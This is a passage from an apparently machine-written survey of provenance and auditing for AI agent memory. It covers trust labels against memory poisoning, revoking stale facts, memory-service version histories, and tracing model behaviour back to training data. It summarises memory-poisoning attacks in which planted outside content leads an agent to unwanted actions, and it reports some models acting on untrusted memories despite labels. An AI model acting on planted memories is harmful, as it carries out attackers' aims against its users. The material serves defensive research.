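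The gate restricts what the agent does with a memory but still lets the agent recall it. For example, the assistant may still use the web page to answer a question about release procedures. Using trust labels to rank memories is riskier. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a score that added a bonus for trusted sources to a memory's similarity to the query. It found no usable setting, because even a moderately similar trusted memory would always outrank an untrusted one. Much of what an agent legitimately knows comes from outside, so such a rule would hide useful memories along with planted ones.

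Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly in a deterministic harness, a program that runs fixed scripts without a live model and always gives the same result. The tests covered three kinds of memory attack. All three succeeded without a defence, and two still succeeded when the software checked only signatures. MemLineage blocked all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. Withholding memories also blocked the attacks but made all four harmless tasks fail.

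In these headline tests, the software recorded every link and gave it a weight of 1.0. The zeros therefore show that the rule and the gate work when the lineage is complete, but they don't show how well software can estimate the lineage. A small test with live models had a similar result. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the unwanted action went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though there were too few trials to rule out a true rate of up to 16% with MemLineage.

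### How far a label travels

If every link in a chain is above the threshold, an untrusted label reaches the end of the chain, because each memory passes it to the next. One weak link is enough to lose it. Ouyang and Hou examined this with a scripted judge whose confidence falls at each step, so that the link at step K has weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The rule compares each weight with τ separately, and the last link in the chain always has the smallest weight. The label therefore survives K steps only if w_K is greater than τ.

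| Steps from the outside source | Weight of the last link | Highest tested threshold that kept the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

By the formula, a system allowing five steps can use any threshold below 0.216. Ouyang and Hou write that it needs 0.10 or less, but 0.10 is only the highest value they tested that works. They tested thresholds of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1, and at five steps the label survived at 0.10 and disappeared at 0.30.

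Ouyang and Hou chose 0.9 and 0.7 for the script and did not measure them on a real model, so a builder shouldn't copy either number. A real judge might give a high score at every step, since a summary of a summary can follow its source closely, or it might give a low score at the first step.

### Links that a model has estimated

MemLineage can set the weights in three ways. The simplest gives a weight of 1.0 to everything in the context. This catches every influence the software recorded, but it also marks many memories as untrusted because of a page that did not influence them. The second uses another language model to score each parent's influence. The third reads the model's internal attention values, which requires access to the model's parameters, and Ouyang and Hou left its evaluation for later work.

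With scored links, the protection depends on a model's scores. If the model scores an untrusted parent too low, or the software never recorded the parent, the rule finds no strong parent and labels the memory as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents. In their tests, this setting also blocked a harmless task that relied on a reminder from the user, because a direct reminder has no parents.

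There is good reason to doubt such estimates. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models which sentences in a document had led to an answer. They then asked the original question again with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

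Their alternative tests for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, instead of relying on the model's opinion. Removing any one of these sentences must change the answer. A memory system could similarly rewrite the summary from the listed sources alone and compare the two versions. A match would show that those sources are sufficient for the model to write the summary, but not that the summary is true, because the model may well invent the same causal link both times.

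Some systems avoid the difficulty by assuming that the links already exist. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, follow links between memories to find the memories that a new fact affects, but they take the links from their benchmark's annotations. They call inferring links from raw text "an unsolved problem in its own right", and say the decisive missing experiment is to run the system with imperfect links.

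Louck built a MemLineage-style gate and tested it on eight live models. The gate failed in 47% of the cases where the content's origin was obscured. In a smaller test with three models, a stricter default stopped the failures caused by the agent's own summaries, but not those caused by a trusted tool passing on outside content. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

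Louck proposes recording the channel through which each item arrived, such as the user, an authenticated tool or the open web, instead of estimating influence. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted, even if reworded, until the user or two independent trusted sources confirm it. No attack on this design succeeded in Louck's tests, but the competing defences in those tests were Louck's own versions, and the guarantee holds only if the software labels every channel correctly. The approach still suits an auditor better, because the software can observe a channel directly but has to estimate influence.

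### What trust labels cost

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 26 November 2026) measured the drawbacks of a similar design on six current models. Each model worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, handling payments and contact details. In one set of runs, outside documents contained 150 false or harmful items per model. Another set had no attacker. The study compared a plain memory with one that only showed the model a trust label for each entry, and one in which the software also enforced the labels.

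| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no labels / shown / enforced | Requests completed without involving the user, no attacker: no labels / shown / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
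| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Showing the label was nearly enough for four of the models. Llama mostly ignored it, and Terra often acted on untrusted memories when it had nothing better. A builder can't assume that a model will follow labels, or keep following them after an update, which is a strong argument for enforcing them in software. The 5% for Llama came entirely from the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten.

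All six models reach 86% because of how Motwani designed the tasks. Fifteen of the 105 relevant requests were the first to need a particular legitimate outside fact, and each required one exchange with the user. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, not with the number of requests. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but real users sometimes won't.

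Sonnet, Luna, Gemini and Haiku completed more requests without the user when the software enforced the labels than when it only showed them. Llama and Terra completed fewer, because enforcement stopped them from using untrusted values. For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, Motwani traces the difference to how the software merged memories. When it combined the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same topic, the merged entry took the untrusted label and later expired, so the model asked the user the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during merging solved the problem.

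Labels also made it possible to clean up the memory afterwards. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. In the plain memory, 67–93% of the planted items the agent had saved were still there, because its notes didn't record which document they came from. With labels, none remained. But the software assigned sources by session, so withdrawing a bad document would also remove any legitimate fact the agent had noted from outside material in the same session. Motwani did not measure how many good memories were lost this way.

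## Replacing outdated facts while keeping the old ones

A memory can be accurate and properly sourced when the agent saves it but still mislead the agent a month later. The release assistant's ten-minute figure was right until the team added tests on 3 March, so no check when the figure was saved could have shown that it would become outdated.

When the new figure arrives, the software can mark the old one as superseded, which keeps it in the history but excludes it from answers about the present. Overwriting the old figure would destroy the history a reviewer needs. Keeping both figures where the assistant can retrieve them would preserve the history, but it would also give the model a false statement whenever someone asks about the tests.

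### The harm from one outdated statement

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether a capable model can cope with seeing both versions of a fact when it knows which is newer. They used FactConsolidation, a task from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench, in which the model reads numbered statements and a higher-numbered statement replaces any lower-numbered one that conflicts with it. The prompt explained this rule.

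Each model answered 74 questions, with four statements in its context for each. In the first condition, these were the latest statement on the subject and three unrelated ones. In the second, the latest statement remained, but the outdated one replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition and 33 (44.6%) in the second. Qwen3-14B also answered all 74 correctly in the first, and 65 (87.8%) in the second. All 50 wrong answers from the two models gave the outdated value.

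In a separate test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the latest statement was always included. Retrieving more context to fix stale answers could therefore make them more common.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect. Its facts are invented, but the outdated values often match reality. In one example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the model's training also favours the outdated answer. Both models are small by current standards, and the newer and larger of the two was much more robust. Still, the result is a warning for designs such as MemFit, which leave the agent to resolve contradictions.

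Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a simple estimate of when such errors make a memory worse than having none. Suppose the software retrieves an outdated value with probability ξ, and the model follows it with probability η. The outdated value adds at least ξη to the error rate, and the memory does net harm once ξη exceeds the benefit of its current facts. In the test with four statements, η was about 0.55 for Qwen2.5 and 0.12 for Qwen3. If a fifth of retrievals returned outdated values, they would add about 11 percentage points of error for Qwen2.5 and 2.4 for Qwen3.

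### TEPA: revoking a memory when the evidence turns

The system that Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026 tries to bring ξ close to zero. TEPA files each observation under a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the claim. For the assistant's note, the key might be "duration of the database tests" and the value "10 minutes". Two observations conflict if they have the same key and different values. Each stored memory also has a creation time, a count of the observations that support it, a count of those that contradict it, and one of three states:

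- **Hypothesis:** a candidate that the agent can't retrieve yet. The software proposes one after three supporting observations.
- **Active:** a memory that the agent can retrieve.
- **Revoked:** a memory that the software has moved to an archive. Reviewers can still read it, and new evidence can make it active again.

With s supporting and f contradicting observations, the software estimates the chance that a memory is still valid as

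q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A candidate with three supporting observations and no contradictions has an estimate of 4/5, which is above the 0.6 needed to become active. The software revokes an active memory if its estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five observations.

This rule reacts slowly when a memory has a long record of success. After seven confirmations and f contradictions, the estimate is 8/(9 + f). It is still 0.308 after 17 contradictions and drops below 0.3 only after the eighteenth, so an agent relying on this rule could follow a wrong memory through 18 failures.

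TEPA also has a faster rule. Once a key has at least three outcomes, the software revokes a memory whose recent success rate is below 0.34. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, two contradictions in a row are enough, because one success in three is 0.333. But two unlucky failures can also revoke a sound memory.

### The reversal test

To test these rules, Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses a tool for each task and learns whether the choice worked. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The tool that worked at the start stayed correct through the first two phases and became the wrong choice in the third, a full reversal. In the fourth phase, the original conditions returned. The agent was never told when a phase began. The table gives average success during the full reversal over 50 runs with different random seeds.

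| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only (everything stays retrievable) | 0.210 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 |
| TEPA without revocation | 0.211 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

The agent that kept everything retrievable did worse than the agent with no memory. TEPA's 0.950 means it failed two of 40 tasks, and its errors came mostly just after the reversal, before enough contradictions had accumulated. Overwriting didn't help because the last-write-wins memory stored only successes, so the agent had nothing new to write while it kept choosing the old tool and failing. A version of the test with real files and software tools gave almost the same results (0.298 without memory, 0.203 for append-only and 0.950 for TEPA).

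TEPA probably does slightly worse than append-only memory when conditions are stable or return to normal. It led by 0.740 during the reversal, which alone would add 0.185 to its average lead over four equal phases. Its actual average lead was 0.167, so it must have trailed slightly over the other three phases combined.

The tasks were deterministic, no language model chose the tools, and the software received a correct key for every observation. These conditions isolate the effect of revocation, but real notes are worded less consistently. For example, "The tests take ten minutes" and "allow an hour for the database suite" would need the same key. The paper leaves testing keys assigned by a language model for later work. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell to 0.777.

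A language model answering FactConsolidation questions scored 89.0% with TEPA and 58.3% with append-only memory. It also scored 89.0% with last-write-wins, so the evidence counts added nothing when new facts were stated outright. In a small test with a much longer history, it answered none of the questions correctly with TEPA and 35% with append-only memory. In another simulation, of users' changing preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out candidates before activating them did no better overall than no memory.

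Keeping revoked memories doesn't provide a complete audit trail either. The paper's list of memory fields doesn't include when a memory was revoked or links to the observations behind its counts. The fast rule depends on the order of recent outcomes, which the two totals don't record, so a reviewer would need a log of individual observations to check whether a revocation followed the rule.

The thresholds also work better for evidence that accumulates over repeated attempts than for corrections from people. The test engineer's message on 6 March would count as one contradiction of the ten-minute figure, so the assistant would keep using that figure. A builder should let an authorised correction take effect at once, for example by ranking sources as LEDGER does.

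### Choosing facts for each question

Revocation applies to a memory as a whole, but whether an old value is useful depends on the question. The ten-minute figure is wrong for planning next week's release and right for explaining February's schedule. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, published in September, propose a design called RD-Forget that decides this afresh for each question. It keeps every original observation in an archive and builds a temporary view of the memory as follows:

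1. A language model, the curator, reads the history and the question. It extracts the facts that bear on the question, including any that later facts have replaced.
2. It assigns each fact to a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope.
3. If an old fact and a current one share a slot, the software marks the old one as superseded and links it to its replacement.
4. For a question about the present, the software offers only current facts. For a question about the past or about how something changed, it can also offer superseded ones.
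5. A language model ranks the entries, and the software passes on as many as fit within 2,048 tokens.

The slots prevent an update from removing too much. In the paper's example, Mira leaves Acme for Beryl, a company in Lyon. Beryl replaces Acme in the slot for Mira's employer, but the slot for Beryl's location doesn't change. The agent can therefore still work out which city Mira's employer is in, even if it learned Beryl's location long before Mira changed jobs.

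Li and Li removed parts of the design one at a time, using GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 86 questions from LoCoMo, 78 from LongMemEval and 100 from a version of FactConsolidation in which each answer requires several facts.

| Version | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | FactConsolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Superseded facts stay active | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
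| Curator doesn't see the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| No shared slots | 86.0 | 89.7 | 64.0 |
| Superseded facts never retrieved | 88.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 |

Leaving superseded facts active lowered scores the most on all three benchmarks. The smallest differences are harder to interpret, because rerunning the complete version changed its score by up to three points. The test conditions were also favourable. The LongMemEval questions came with only the relevant conversations, and the software relied partly on task labels, which real users don't supply, to identify questions about the past. The same model built the views, wrote the answers and, on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, judged them.

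RD-Forget also takes a lot of processing for long histories, because the curator has to read the history before it can build a view. The limit of 2,048 tokens applies only to the finished view. For audits, the builder should save each view along with the answer. The archive holds everything the agent could have used, but the model received only the view, and a curator run again months later might select different facts.

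### Withdrawing what followed from the old fact

By the time a fact goes out of date, the agent may have drawn other conclusions from it. Suppose the assistant used the ten-minute test duration to work out that a release starting at 14:00 would finish by 15:00, and saved that as a separate note. Superseding the test duration does not change the note about the finishing time.

AI researchers worked on this problem decades before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. Each reason, or justification, has one list of beliefs that must be held and another of beliefs that must not be. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise.

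In the example, the belief that the release will finish by 15:00 could have a justification with "the release starts at 14:00" and "the tests take ten minutes" on the first list, and "the test server is down" on the second. When the ten-minute figure goes out, the system follows the links forward and takes the finishing time out too, unless another justification supports it. It does the same if the server fails. Two beliefs can't stay in only because they support each other. If the system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of them.

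Beliefs that are out stay in the system with their justifications. If the ten-minute figure becomes true again, the program can restore the conclusion without deriving it again. This is an early form of separating what a system stores from what it uses. The justifications also let a person see why the program holds a belief by tracing it back to its premises.

The drawback is that the system has to store the justifications and, after each change, update the status of every belief the change affects. Doyle's system also works with only one set of beliefs at a time, so comparing two possible schedules means switching between them and updating the statuses with each switch.

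Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) removes the need to switch. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. The finishing time might follow from {14:00 start, ten-minute tests} or from {14:00 start, second test server}. To find what holds without the ten-minute assumption, the program looks for beliefs with a set that doesn't include it. However, n assumptions can form 2^n sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer's system discards sets that lead to contradictions and sets that contain a smaller sufficient set, but labels can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

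These systems received their justifications from a program that recorded which beliefs it used in each step. A language model provides no such record, and the research on derived memories found that the links software estimates for it are often wrong. The "in" and "out" labels also describe only current beliefs, so an auditor would need a dated log to learn what the system believed last month.

### Repairing memories or reading the sources again

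An agent could avoid the labor of tracking dependencies by reading the current sources each time instead of storing conclusions. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these approaches in October, using public records from intensive care units and two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The agent's main task was to list a patient's medications after someone had withdrawn or replaced a document.

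The memory systems extracted facts from each document, summarised it, and then wrote an overall summary. A graph linked these facts and summaries to the document versions they came from. After a change, "local repair" recomputed only the items that depended on the changed document, while "rebuild" recomputed everything. The re-reading agent kept no memory and received the current documents in its prompt.

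Local repair used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding to handle the change itself. But on 20 patients held back for the test, it used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading over the whole process, from first reading the documents to writing the final list. The records were only a few hundred tokens long, so the extracted facts and summaries took up more space than the originals.

Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding documents irrelevant to the task. After 2 to 14 uses, memory was now cheaper than re-reading everything, partly because many extractions hit a length limit and lost content. Re-reading only the relevant documents was the cheapest method at every length. The study didn't test records with large amounts of relevant text, where a compact memory would help more.

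To test accuracy, Chu replaced one medication order for each of 13 patients with a version with double the dose strength. The table shows how many medication lists included the new strength.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read the documents | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Rebuild the memory | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Local repair | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Leave derived memories unchanged | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

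When the derived memories were left unchanged, each model listed the old strength for 8 of the 13 patients, which is the failure truth maintenance was meant to prevent. With rebuilding and local repair, the models left the new strength out of their lists 18 times in total, although the memory had been updated and the new strength was in the prompt each time.

The advantage of re-reading is not yet firmly established. Re-reading also led to more omissions of other medications, so it was not clearly better at producing lists that had both the new strength and all the other medications. In a follow-up with 19 other patients, the lists made by re-reading again included every new strength, but none of the four planned statistical tests reached significance.

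Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a blog post of October 2026, recommends using the kind of fact to decide whether an agent should remember it or look it up. In its example, a manager tells an agent that a project is due on 15 December, and the date in the official planning system later changes to 18 November. The agent should remember how the manager likes summaries written, but look up the date each time. The release assistant could likewise read the duration of the latest test run from the test server's log. A reviewer would then need old versions of the log, because the current version can't show what the assistant read in March.

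### What products keep

Several products already keep some history of replaced facts. One is Zep, a memory service that Rasmussen and colleagues described in a 2025 paper. It stores facts as links in a graph, with times on both of the clocks described earlier. A language model compares each new fact with related old ones. If the new fact contradicts an old one, Zep keeps the old fact and gives it an end date. Each fact also points back to the messages it came from.

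Mem0, another widely used memory system, took a simpler approach in the 2025 paper by Chhikara and colleagues. For each new fact, a language model chooses whether to add it, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. An update or deletion changes the store that the agent searches, so any history has to come from a separate log. Mem0's graph-based variant marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

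Marking a fact as outdated helps the agent only if retrieval takes the mark into account. Chu cites a 2026 study in which Shen and colleagues found that none of five memory systems enforced the withdrawal of facts in every case. By default, Graphiti, the software behind Zep, returned both the withdrawn record and its replacement, and ranked the withdrawn one first. Mem0 did the same only when the researchers overrode its default filter.

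Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* and Letta's *MemFS* describe version histories in three larger services. Microsoft describes a memory service, still in preview, that uses language models to merge similar memories and resolve conflicting ones, but its overview doesn't mention a version history.

| Service | What remains after a change | How long it remains | What is missing |
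|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic memory stores | An unchangeable copy of each version, with who or what made the change | 30 days, or longer for the most recent versions | The evidence for the change |
| Google Cloud Memory Bank | A snapshot, plus the newly extracted facts before the software merged them | 365 days by default, but up to 48 hours once the memory is deleted | The source, unless the developer adds a label, and any change made with revisions switched off |
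| Letta MemFS | A commit in git, a version-control system | As long as someone keeps the repository | Edits that the agent has not committed |
| Microsoft Foundry memory | The current item | Until someone deletes it or it expires | The earlier wording |

The 48-hour limit in Google's service could matter a lot because its software may delete a memory on its own when new information invalidates it. Suppose it deleted the ten-minute figure when the engineer's message arrived on Friday 6 March at 14:10. The old versions would become inaccessible by Sunday afternoon, before the reviewer arrives on Monday. If the software updated the memory instead, the old version would normally last a year. A builder who needs the history should copy revisions elsewhere as they appear. Anthropic gives similar advice to customers who want to keep versions beyond its retention period.

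The histories also differ in how well they identify who made a change. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* distinguishes changes by a user, an API key (a credential for a program), a service account and an agent session. When an agent makes an edit, the record includes the session but not the person who started it, so a reviewer has to look that person up separately. Google's documented examples of revisions have no field for the person or program responsible.

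Letta's use of git gives builders some protection against tampering. Git links its commits in a hash chain, so anyone who keeps an outside copy of the latest hash can detect a rewritten history. In Letta's system, a background process reviews recent conversations and saves what seems important, with a commit message describing the change. The message helps a reviewer find the right commit, but the agent writes it, so the reviewer still needs to check it against the conversation.

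Microsoft's *Update a memory item* documents a request that contains the new text of a memory but has no field for a reason or a source. Microsoft's Agent Memory Toolkit, built on its Cosmos DB database, looks for contradictory facts and marks the superseded records as deleted but keeps them as an audit trail. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes storing memory in plain text files that developers can put under version control themselves.

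None of the four services in the table documents a separate field for when a fact was true. The best of these histories would show the reviewer that the assistant's figure changed on 6 March, but not that the tests had slowed down three days earlier, unless somebody had written that date in the note.

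## Accounting for what is learned in the model's weights

A memory service can keep the old wording of a note because each note is stored separately. If the developers instead train the model on the new test duration, they make small changes to a very large number of weights, and the resulting weights don't show which changes came from the engineer's message. To account for what the model learned, developers can log everything needed to repeat the training, estimate afterwards which examples mattered, or keep each update in a separate file.

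### What one update does

In one training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise as that weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

An example with two weights shows how this mixes the sources. Suppose a model estimates the length of a release in hours as a × (database changes) + b × (new features), and both weights start at 0. After each release, the software adds 0.1 × (actual hours − estimated hours) × (the weight's input) to each weight, where 0.1 is the step size. Release A had one database change and one new feature, and took 2 hours. Release B had one database change and two new features, and took 3 hours.

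| Order of training | Weights after the first release | Weights after the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | a = 0.20, b = 0.20 | a = 0.44, b = 0.68 |
| B, then A | a = 0.30, b = 0.60 | a = 0.41, b = 0.71 |

Both releases changed both weights, so we can't attribute either weight to one release alone. Release B added 0.48 to b when it came second and 0.60 when it came first, so we need to know the order to say how much of b is due to release B.

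Training a language model on a single sentence can change nearly all of its trainable weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) taught new facts to a model with 27 billion weights and measured where the changes occurred. The four quarters of the model's layers, from input to output, accounted for 23.5%, 24.7%, 24.6% and 27.2% of the total change.

Developers also commonly train language models with Adam, an algorithm that keeps running averages of earlier gradients and of their squares. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore treat the state of such a run as the weights together with these averages. So the size of the step that the engineer's message causes depends partly on earlier batches.

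### Rebuilding a past model from a log

Re-execution means that a reviewer repeats a training run from a record of it. The record must contain the starting weights, the text of every example, the order and grouping of the examples, the settings, the seeds (the numbers that start the random number generators), and the exact versions of the software and hardware.

The table compares storage for a model with 8 billion weights that learns from a million tokens a day, the amount used in the earlier estimate for agent logs.

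| What the builder saves each day | Per day | Per year | How a reviewer gets a past model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, at 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 5.8 TB | Load it |
| The weights and Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes per average | 80 GB | 29 TB | Load it, and continue the training if needed |
| The new training text, in order | 4 MB | 1.5 GB | Repeat every update since the last saved state |

The log is about 4,000 times smaller than daily copies of the weights, but rebuilding the model as it was on 4 March could mean repeating months of training. Also saving the full state once a month would limit that retraining to one month's updates and take just under 1 TB of storage a year.

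The rebuilt model may not match the original. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary with the chip, the software and the timing. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so tiny differences can grow.

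In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two runs with identical settings and the same seed recalled 41.3% and 34.9% of 10,000 new facts. In another experiment, the same code, seed and settings gave 36.9% on one type of GPU and 34.0% on another. They had not forced the GPUs to use deterministic routines, so a more careful set-up should give more consistent results. But in one comparison, two machines gave slightly different scores for the same model on a test text before any training (11.3589 and 11.3625).

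Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for differences between the original training run and a rerun. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the batches used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the saved weights at the end. Short intervals give rounding differences little time to grow. Deciding what counts as close is difficult, because a forger can exploit any tolerance, and one that is too tight would reject honest runs.

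*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead proposes a way to reproduce the weights exactly. The trainer computes at higher precision than the final result needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records how it rounded them. An auditor who repeats the training on different hardware follows that record wherever their own result might have rounded the other way. The two can then compare fingerprints of the weights rather than measure how far apart the weights are.

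The method slows training and uses extra storage, mostly for rounding decisions that the auditor never needs. Large models need distributed training, in which many machines share the work, but the paper leaves this to later research. Everyone also has to trust the auditor, and a company with a closed model has to let the auditor see its weights. Systems based on cryptographic proofs do not need a trusted auditor.

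Until builders can routinely rerun training and get exactly the same result, anyone who needs to know which weights produced an answer in March should save them. The training log is then evidence of how those weights came about, and a reviewer can check it by rerunning short stretches of training.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Even a perfect rebuild would not show which examples taught the model a particular behaviour. The direct test is to leave out an example, train again and compare, but doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

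influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that item at the final weights. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around those weights. The formula measures whether the two items push the weights in similar directions, adjusted for how easily the weights move in each direction. With n training examples, removing z should change the loss on z′ by about influence/n.

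Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its estimate of how long the database tests take. The developers train it on runs of 10, 20 and 60 minutes, with the loss ½(θ − duration)². The best θ is the mean, 30, and H is 1. A new run then takes 60 minutes, and a reviewer asks which training example is responsible for the error.

| Example removed | Influence | Predicted change in loss | True change after retraining |
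|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −600 | −200 | −250 |
| 20 minutes | −300 | −100 | −137.5 |
| 60 minutes | +900 | +300 | +562.5 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly, with the 10-minute run as the most harmful. It underestimates every change because it treats a removal as a tiny adjustment, and here each example is a third of the data.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss often has directions that are flat or curve downwards. The standard corrections make H invertible, but they also change what the formula estimates. Scoring examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If the same error appears in fifty documents, removing any one of them may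 change almost nothing.

Nobody can compute H in full for a large model. With 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it or ignore it. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that the gradient for one example is as large as the model, which is 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Most methods therefore compress the gradients before comparing them.

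### How well attribution predicts a removal

Ilyas and Engstrom measured the accuracy of such estimates by dropping a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the true losses with the predicted ones over many such subsets. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, on examples of instructions and answers. The predictions of their method, MAGIC, reached a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while two leading earlier methods did no better than guessing.

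MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run, without using the Hessian, and computes at each step how a slight change in the weight given to each example would have affected the final output. It needs the batch and the state of the model at every step, so it relies on the same log as re-execution. It also needs a fixed starting point and data order, so a developer who never recorded the order of the batches can't use it later.

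For each output under investigation, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, and is clearly lower at 20% than at 1%. The test also removed random subsets, whereas a reviewer usually suspects particular documents. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the computation needed to study many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs, so the method measures a few informative combinations and estimates the individual results from those. It outperformed other methods that used the same number of passes, but the language model in the tests had only 92 million weights.

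Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples with the highest influence scores contain what the model learned, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the training sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test questions that the original model got right and the second model got wrong and, for each one, examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence.

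For the pattern in sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", 30% did, although a plain keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained the fact in a general corpus, and at most 26% in Wikipedia. With one of the methods on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France.

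Some facts may not be traceable to a small set of sources. The Wikipedia model gave the right answer for about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The researchers then removed the sentences linking each pair of names, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained the model. It lost 261 of those facts, which leaves about 400 that it still got right. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also guess an answer from related text. The retrained model got some questions right that the original had got wrong. For example, it correctly chose Prague as the Czech capital after the sentences about Warsaw were removed.

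These models were small and each was trained only once, but other research is also mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

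An attribution score is therefore a lead for an investigator to check. A provenance record should list it as an inferred link, with the name and version of the method that produced it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a wrong score could cause someone to assign unwarranted blame or remove the wrong data.

### A separate file for each update

In-Cell Learning (Liu and colleagues, third version, 1 September 2026) keeps new learning separate from the released model. Developers often release models compressed to 4 bits per weight. The file stores each weight as a code from 0 to 15, and each block of weights shares a scale. This compression, called quantization, rounds many nearby values to the same code. A cell is the interval of values that share a code.

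Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so that interval is the cell. The method leaves a margin of 1% of the cell's width at each end, which leaves the range from 0.151 to 0.249. The distance from the stored value to the nearer end of this range, 0.049, is the room M. An update then sets

new weight = stored weight + M × tanh(s × u)

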